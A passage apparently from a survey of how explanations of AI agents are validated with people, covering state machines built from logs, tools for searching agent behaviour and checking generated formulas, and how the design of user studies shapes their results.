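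### Would a state diagram be easier to validate?

A rule about finite runs can be converted into a state machine that reads a run step by step and accepts runs that obey the rule. The puddle rule becomes a machine with 18 states, most of which just count steps. The diagram is much larger than the one-line formula, but it makes the fault easier to find. From step 6 onward, the arrows marked "puddle" no longer lead to the rejecting state. A person who checked every "puddle" arrow would notice this without having to imagine any routes.

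Diagrams help with checking because they represent an enormous number of runs with a limited number of arrows. A reader can settle some requirements by checking the arrows one at a time. For the small robot in the first section, checking six table entries is enough to show that it never drives forward on "blocked". Other requirements, such as staying put until the path is clear, depend on several steps in a row, so the reader has to follow sequences of arrows.

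An extracted Moore machine also constrains the agent more than a set of rules does. Rules let the agent choose among many plans, but a Moore machine fixes the action in each state, so runs differ only when the agent's observations differ. For both reasons, the 45% figure from capture the flag does not estimate how well people would validate a state machine.

The habit of stopping at the first good run could still easily carry over to diagrams, because nothing in a diagram makes readers check the remaining arrows. Misreading "until" would matter less for the diagram but could still affect how people understand the requirement. There appears to be no experiment in which people validate the same behavior from both a formula and a state diagram. In the experiment by Shefin and colleagues, people did fairly well at choosing the safer of two agents from a policy graph, but that task is easier because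 it only requires a comparison.

### State machines made from program logs

The evidence from software engineering is more encouraging. Programs often log what they do, and developers read the log to find out why something went wrong. *Behavioral Resource-Aware Model Inference* (Ohmann, Herzberg and colleagues, 2014) presents Perfume, a tool that turns such a log into a state machine whose arrows also show the time or memory each event used.

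In one example, a program tests network connections and sometimes reports a problem. Its log shows two broadband connections that go through the same events, but one ends in "OK" and the other in "problem". Older tools merge the two paths, while Perfume keeps them separate because the second query took 1.4 seconds in one case and 6.2 seconds in the other. The resulting diagram suggests that slow responses lead to the problem report, but the log has only one broadband connection with each outcome, so this is a hypothesis for the developer to test.

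In a study, 13 academic developers answered 12% more questions correctly with state machines from a tool called Perfume than with logs alone, and took 12% less time. *Assignment to evaluate methods of understanding a system's behavior* is a questionnaire for comparing such tools. Each person answers questions about one system using only its log, a second using the log and a Perfume machine, and a third using the log and a machine from an older tool called Synoptic. Perfume's lead over Synoptic in the study was only about 4%, so much of the benefit seems to come from having any state machine at all, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

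Ohmann, Stanley and colleagues (2016), in *Visually Reasoning about System and Resource Behavior*, tested an interactive version of Perfume on 40 students with an average of five years' programming experience. Each student looked for a bug in a music player and another in a video game, using only the log for one program and both the log and Perfume for the other. For each program, the students answered eight questions that led up to the bug.

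| | Log only | Log and Perfume |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.1% | 91.0% |
| Average time | 1,569 seconds | 1,325 seconds |

Accuracy improved by about half a question out of eight, which is only just statistically significant. The 15.5% reduction in time narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Even so, this is one of the few experiments in which people with a state machine did better on a task close to real debugging.

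The diagram may not account for all of the benefit. Perfume also lists properties that hold throughout the log, such as "pausing is always followed by saving the song", and it highlights the relevant log lines when the user clicks on an arrow. A student could have answered some questions from the list alone. Perfume deliberately generalizes, so its machine permits sequences that never occurred, and the links to the log also let a developer check which ones did.

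These results are compatible with those from capture the flag. The state machine was compared with a long raw log, which is easy to improve on, and the participants were programmers. The questions also guided them toward one fault, whereas a validator has to decide whether any fault exists.

### Searching for clips of an agent

In some tools, a program reads the exact description and the user never sees it. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets a person request video clips of an agent by specifying conditions the clips must match. For a simulated car, the person might use drop-down menus to request clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, with the car behind another vehicle throughout.

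ASQ-IT translates the request into temporal logic and then into a state machine. The machine reads the recordings until it reaches a point where a matching clip could end. A reversed version of the machine then reads backward to find where the clip starts. The person sees only the menus and the clips.

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether 40 people without training in logic could understand the menus. After about ten minutes of instruction, they matched requests to clips or to written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions. Around 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and accuracy on all six was above the 25% expected from guessing. Most wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking the condition on the whole clip. Overlooking that condition means checking the start and end of a run but not what happens in between, which would also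 be a serious mistake in validation.

The thirteen graduate students mentioned in the first section had to find the event that made a simulated car start trying to hit other cars. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched a fixed set of highlight videos. They named a likely event after seeing two examples, investigated it with ASQ-IT or the videos, and gave a final answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 3.

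| | First guess | Final answer | Exact event in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| Highlight videos | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

People who used ASQ-IT improved, while those who watched videos got worse. Three of the five people in the video group first identified the right event, then switched to a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't request the clips that would have shown them which was right. But the video group also started with better guesses, which left less room to improve, and with thirteen people the difference could be due to chance.

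ASQ-IT makes it easy to look for a counterexample once a person has a guess about how an agent behaves, but it doesn't help them come up with the guess. It also searches only recorded behaviour, so if a search for collisions returns nothing, the agent may still collide in an unrecorded situation.

### Judging examples instead of expressions

Language models readily turn a sentence into a formal expression, but users often can't check the result. A 2026 tool called pick helps by choosing examples for the user to judge. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues have a model write several candidate expressions, and pick finds concrete cases on which the candidates disagree. The user accepts or rejects each case, and pick drops a candidate after two judgments against it.

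Suppose a user wants the rule "whenever red is on, blue will be on then or later". One candidate starts with "always" and another doesn't. The program could show the user a run in which red is off at first and comes on at the second step, but blue never comes on. Only the candidate without "always" allows this run, so a user who rejects the run also rejects the misreading that Greenman and colleagues found, without needing to know about it.

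Prasad and colleagues compared pick with simply choosing an expression from a list. They tested regular expressions, which are patterns for text, and access-control policies, which say who may do what with which files or machines. Each group had 50 people recruited online. The table shows the share who got each problem right:

| Problem | Chose from a list | pick with candidates visible | pick with candidates hidden |
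|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People did better with pick on every problem, and on five of the seven the improvement was statistically significant for at least one version of the tool. Showing people the candidates made no significant difference. Without the tool, familiarity with the notation did little to prevent mistakes. Of the 13 people who chose from a list and said they regularly used regular expressions, none solved both the a-and-b problem and the dates problem.

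The result for dates may overstate how well pick works. None of the candidates was right, so eliminating them all was correct, but a careless user who wrongly rejected a few cases could have done the same. On the access-control problems, people with pick were two to four times as likely to eliminate every candidate as people with the list, even though a correct policy was available. Ending with no answer is safer than ending with a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the user understood the problem.

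In a test on temporal logic, 50 people who weren't assumed to have any training used pick on three problems and were right 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, one of them by Greenman and colleagues, people trained in the logic were right 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems. But the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while the people using pick only judged runs, and the right formula was always among the candidates. The comparison shows how much easier the task becomes when a program handles the notation, but not that novices understand the logic as well as trained people do.

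Regular expressions and state machines can describe the same sets of sequences, so the same approach should work for two machines extracted from one network. A program could find an input sequence on which they differ, and an engineer could decide which response is right. But this comparison would not reveal a fault that both machines share.

### Why did the machine do that?

Cuartas Granada and colleagues show that following the path through the diagram can mislead someone debugging a single decision. In one of their examples, a six-state machine accepts the word bbbbb. The first two b's take it to an accepting state, where it stays, so a person tracing the path would probably say that those two letters are the reason. But the third b is enough on its own, because the machine accepts every five-letter word with a b in that position.

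Besides the minimal reasons described in the first section, the algorithm computes the smallest changes to the input that could produce a different result. When the small robot turns after reading clear, blocked, blocked, changing either "blocked" to "clear" gives a different action. Every complete reason for a decision has to include at least one input from each possible change, so the reason for the robot's turn has to include both "blocked" readings. The algorithm uses this connection to find all the explanations of both kinds.

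The method is most useful when the machine is too large to read. For example, a machine that accepts a word if its tenth letter from the end is an a needs at least 1,024 states, because it has to store the last ten letters. Yet one letter explains each decision, so a person could understand the decision without looking at the diagram.

Some explanations are longer. In the tests by Cuartas Granada and colleagues, a decision had an average of 50 minimal reasons, and each reason contained an average of 11 inputs. The researchers summarize these reasons by calculating the share in which each input appears. For example, if a decision has two reasons, one consisting of the first and second letters and the other of the first and fourth, the first letter scores 1, the second and fourth score 0.5, and the third scores 0. These scores are easier to read than the full list of reasons, but they don't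 show which inputs work together.

The tests measured only speed. When the program finished, it took about 20 seconds on average to find all the explanations, but it hit the ten-minute limit on around a thousand of the maze problems. The researchers say they did not test how meaningful the explanations are to people. The explanations are provably correct for the machine, but not for a network that it approximates.

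## How the choice of test changes the apparent result

Decision trees helped people predict what a simulated car would do but did not help them judge rules for capture the flag. The two tasks are very different, which probably explains much of the contrast. But smaller choices in a test's design can also make the same explanation look clear or useless.

### What guessing would score

A test that counts correct predictions can give a higher score to someone who understands less. Suppose people use a diagram to predict what a robot does in 100 recorded situations, and the robot drives forward in 80 of them and brakes in 20. Someone who ignores the diagram and always answers "forward" scores 80%. Someone who studies the diagram and gets three-quarters of each kind right scores 75%, with 60 correct answers for driving forward and 15 for braking.

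Balancing the situations fixes this. With 50 of each kind, the first person's score drops to 50% and the second person's stays at 75%. But a balanced score doesn't estimate how often a person would be right in ordinary use, where the robot mostly drives forward. Researchers who want both figures can report accuracy for each action separately.

A test can also ask about changed inputs. The reader sees a situation and the robot's action, then predicts what the robot would do if something changed, such as a sensor reading. Suppose the robot originally drives forward in 80 cases and brakes in 20, and half of the changes in each group alter its action. Always answering "the same as before" then scores 50%. Always answering "forward" also scores 50%, despite the original imbalance, because the robot still drives forward in 40 of the 80 forward cases and starts to do so in 10 of the 20 braking cases.

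When a network is usually right, people can take a less obvious shortcut and predict its output by judging the input themselves. If the network classifies 81% of film reviews correctly, someone who judges the reviews perfectly can predict its output 81% of the time without using the explanation.

### What the explanation adds

Hase and Bansal designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) to rule out such shortcuts. They showed the network's correct and incorrect outputs equally often, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. They made people answer every question, because an explanation that covers only a few cases could otherwise look better than it is. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test questions, because some explanations practically give away the output.

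Their forward test had four steps:

1. People studied 16 examples with the network's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, people saw an input and the network's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

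The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about two networks, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people received explanations:

| Explanation | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
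|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most influential features | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule under which the output rarely changes | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: the most similar known case | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: steps to an input with a different output | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of data, LIME raised accuracy by a significant 11.3 points on the personal records but by only 1.0 on the reviews. In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

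Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. But no group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the gains. Even with a comparison group, an explanation can look too good if the test uses unusual situations, as in the Mountain Car experiment, where intuition misled nearly everyone without a graph.

### Whether the explanation stays on the screen

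The prototype explanations helped only in the counterfactual test, where people could see them while answering. In the forward test, people had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some said this was difficult.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, found that hiding an explanation can reduce people's accuracy more for one format than another. Their 340 participants completed 27,600 trials in which they predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. The explanation was a decision tree, a set of weights to multiply by the attributes, or both. People found the tree harder to recall than to read, and their predictions were significantly less accurate when they had to rely on memory, which didn't happen with the weights.

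The results also depended on the data. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes affect the class roughly linearly, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where the relationship isn't linear. A researcher who tested wines with the explanation hidden might therefore conclude that weights are easier to understand than trees, while one who tested mushrooms with the explanation visible might conclude the opposite.

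People also did worse on counterfactual questions than on forward ones. To answer a counterfactual question, they had to change one attribute themselves so that the network would give a different answer. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original proposal to ask people what would have to change. Hase and Bansal instead asked people for the result of a given change, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does the same to test explanations of language models. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version is closer to validation, because people have to search for the case that matters.

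### Predicting an action or recognizing a goal

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) compare several questions researchers could ask people about an agent. If researchers ask for the agent's next action, the answer is easy to check but may be easy to guess, and it reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. A next-action test also can't fairly evaluate explanations that state the action. Asking about the agent's goal avoids these problems, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each possible goal.

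*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use explanations to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained four agents, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw a screen from the game with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The same 20 screens appeared with explanations of all four agents, so people couldn't work out the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would score 25%.

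| Explanation | Right goal | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With the sentence, people would have scored almost perfectly on a test of predicting the next action, but it barely helped them recognize the goal. They still rated their understanding about as highly as with the video.

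Accuracy also varied by goal, which the averages don't show. With the reward forecast, people recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life about half of the time, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but they were close to chance on the other three. With the sentence, they were right 46.5% of the time when the goal was survival. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so they would have been right about 36% of the time on that goal even if the sentences had not helped. Favoring "survive" could not raise their overall score, because each goal came up equally often.

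### From simplified tasks to real decisions

All of these are tests of people on simplified tasks, the middle one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation:

| Level | What it involves | Example for a warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | experts doing the real task, or part of it | technicians use a state diagram to find a fault |
| Human-grounded | people, often without expertise, doing a simplified task | online recruits predict the robot's next action |
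| Functionally grounded | a formal measure and no people | a program counts the diagram's states |

Experiments with experts give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using these experiments to compare the explanation with one written by a person. Simplified tasks cost less and allow larger groups, but Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which of these tasks preserve what matters in the real one. Measures that don't involve people may be suitable when a method is still immature or when an experiment would be unethical.

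*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a simplified task gives the same result as having people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. In one experiment, participants predicted whether the AI would say that a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. In the other, they saw the AI's answer and decided for themselves whether the fat content was above that percentage.

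| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 183 | 102, of whom 65 saw explanations |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, ingredients | 41% | 48% |
| Explanation that most people preferred | similar meals (62%) | ingredients (63%) |

The prediction task showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations. In the decision task, people were much better at overruling a wrong answer when they had been shown similar meals. Their preferences also reversed between the tasks, and in the decision task most people preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

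Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. This fits the Minecraft experiments by Paleja and colleagues, in which decision trees helped people who were watching a robot but not people who were building with it. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 other people to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but the group was too small to establish that.

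The score that a simple strategy would get also matters here. In the prediction task, people averaged 64%, but they could see the meal's true fat content and would have scored about 75% by giving the true answer. In the decision task, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers, and 74% with its answers and explanations. The explanations helped, but people would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI.

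The decision task was still an online exercise about pictures of food, and the participants had no stake in the meals. The study shows that results from a simplified task can wrongly predict results from a more realistic one, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Scoring a policy without readers

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried to avoid the cost of user studies. They trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate neural networks that play games or control simulated robots. These policies were linear formulas, decision trees, smaller neural networks, or oblique trees, in which one test can combine several features.

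They then "unfolded" each policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that carries out one operation after another. For Mountain Car, a linear policy becomes three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, followed by comparisons that select the action with the largest sum. Kohler and colleagues measured two properties of the program:

- **Time per decision**, which stands for the effort of working out one action.
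- **Size in bytes**, which stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Lipton distinguished two meanings of "simple enough to step through", one based on the model's size and the other on the time it takes to work through a prediction. A deep tree can therefore take less time to step through than a small neural network, even though the tree is larger.

Unfolding makes a large difference. When policies weren't unfolded, those of the same type scored almost the same even if one had far more parameters than another, because ready-made software hid the extra work. After unfolding them, Kohler and colleagues reached similar conclusions to earlier user studies, which had found that trees are easier to understand than equation-based models and that a tree's size matters. But the team didn't test its own policies on people. The agreement is also only about broad types of model, so it doesn't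 show that the scores would correctly rank two particular trees.

The measures don't reflect differences in presentation. The tree, the two texts and the program that Tambwekar and Gombolay tested all described one driving policy, so they should unfold into equivalent code and get essentially the same score. Yet people predicted what the car would do better with the tree than with either text. Replacing meaningful feature names with arbitrary ones of the same length would not change the scores either. Arithmetic is another problem, because a computer multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them, while most people find multiplying harder.

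*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) instead trains a program to do the reader's task from the explanations. The researchers compared its results with those of people doing the same task, including the participants in Hase and Bansal's forward test. This is a more direct check than agreement with general findings about trees. However, because the program always processes the whole explanation, it can't show whether a busy person would read it.

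### Easy explanations and confident misreadings

Most tests cover only information that the explanation contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues also tested people on information the explanation left out. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of models that predict the risk of disease. For each explanation, people judged one statement about each kind of information as true, false or impossible to infer.

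For example, a bar chart showed how important each factor was to the model overall. A reader could see that glucose mattered most, but not whether raising someone's body mass index would increase their predicted risk. The chart was accurate, but anyone who used it to judge whether a factor raised or lowered risk had read too much into it.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how two factors change the prediction | 85% |
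| Bar chart of each factor's importance | 68% |
| Sentence giving a change that would lower the risk | 53% |
| The model itself, as a decision tree or a formula | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements about missing information. They did best with the sentence, at 39%, and significantly worse with the map and the bar chart, the two explanations they had read most accurately. People who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were also more confident than people who recognized that they couldn't. People who saw explanations of a decision tree were worse at recognizing missing information than those who saw explanations of a formula.

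Some of this may reflect how people answer questionnaires. The right answer about missing information was always "cannot infer", which people may avoid because they assume a question has an answer. Someone who never chose it and guessed between "true" and "false" would score 50% on the first type of statement and zero on the second. People who saw the model itself scored no better than 50% on the first type. But a general reluctance to answer "cannot infer" wouldn't by itself explain why people avoided it more with some explanations than with others.

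Towers and colleagues also found that when people were given only the agent's next action and said they were very confident about its goal, they were right 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The heat maps misled people more consistently, with the most popular answer wrong for every goal.

State diagrams could lead readers to make similar mistakes about an agent's reasons, and a test that asked only for the agent's next action would still mark those readers as fully correct.

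### Who takes part and whose answers count

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies of explanations. The studies had between 3 and 680 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. Only 34 reported how much the participants knew about AI, which makes it hard to tell whom the results apply to. Hase and Bansal required a technical course because their explanations involved probabilities, whereas 79% of the people in the study by Xuan and colleagues knew little or nothing about machine learning. The same explanation might get very different results from these two groups.

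Researchers also have to decide whose answers to analyze. Many exclude people who fail practice questions, which can reverse a comparison if one format is harder to learn. Suppose 100 people receive a diagram and another 100 receive a text, and each person then answers yes-or-no questions (the numbers are made up):

| | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass the practice questions | 40 | 90 |
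| Accuracy of those who pass | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy of those who fail | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of everyone | 66% | 81.5% |

The diagram produces better results than the text among people who pass, but worse results among all participants. The result for people who pass might matter to a company that can train its engineers, and the result for all participants to one that prints the explanation in a manual. But comparing only people who pass is less fair, because the 40 who mastered the diagram may be more able than the 90 who mastered the text.

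Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who gave wrong answers to questions such as what color the sky is. This removes careless participants without favoring any format. The headline result for CAPS is based on answers selected by how long they took, which is riskier because the format can affect how quickly people answer.

### How many papers test their claims on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned some form of human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of these (0.7% of all the papers) had tested an explanation on people. Two of the researchers, Hurley and Siu, had also led the capture-the-flag experiments.

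The true share is probably higher. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Judging by the abstract, the search would also miss the paper by Buçinca and colleagues, who analyzed data from 285 people in their two main experiments. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that such searches are imprecise, but point out that even ten times as many tests would bring the share to only 7%.

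Researchers found higher rates in smaller surveys, where they examined the papers more closely. Suh and colleagues cite one survey that found user tests in about a fifth of 300 papers from leading conferences, and another that found them in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. Towers and colleagues cite a third, which found them in 16 of 74 papers in the same field. These figures suggest that between a fifth and a third of papers in the surveyed areas include user tests, so most don't test their claims with people.

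The quality of the tests varies as well. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as tested, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked people only whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously flawed alternative.
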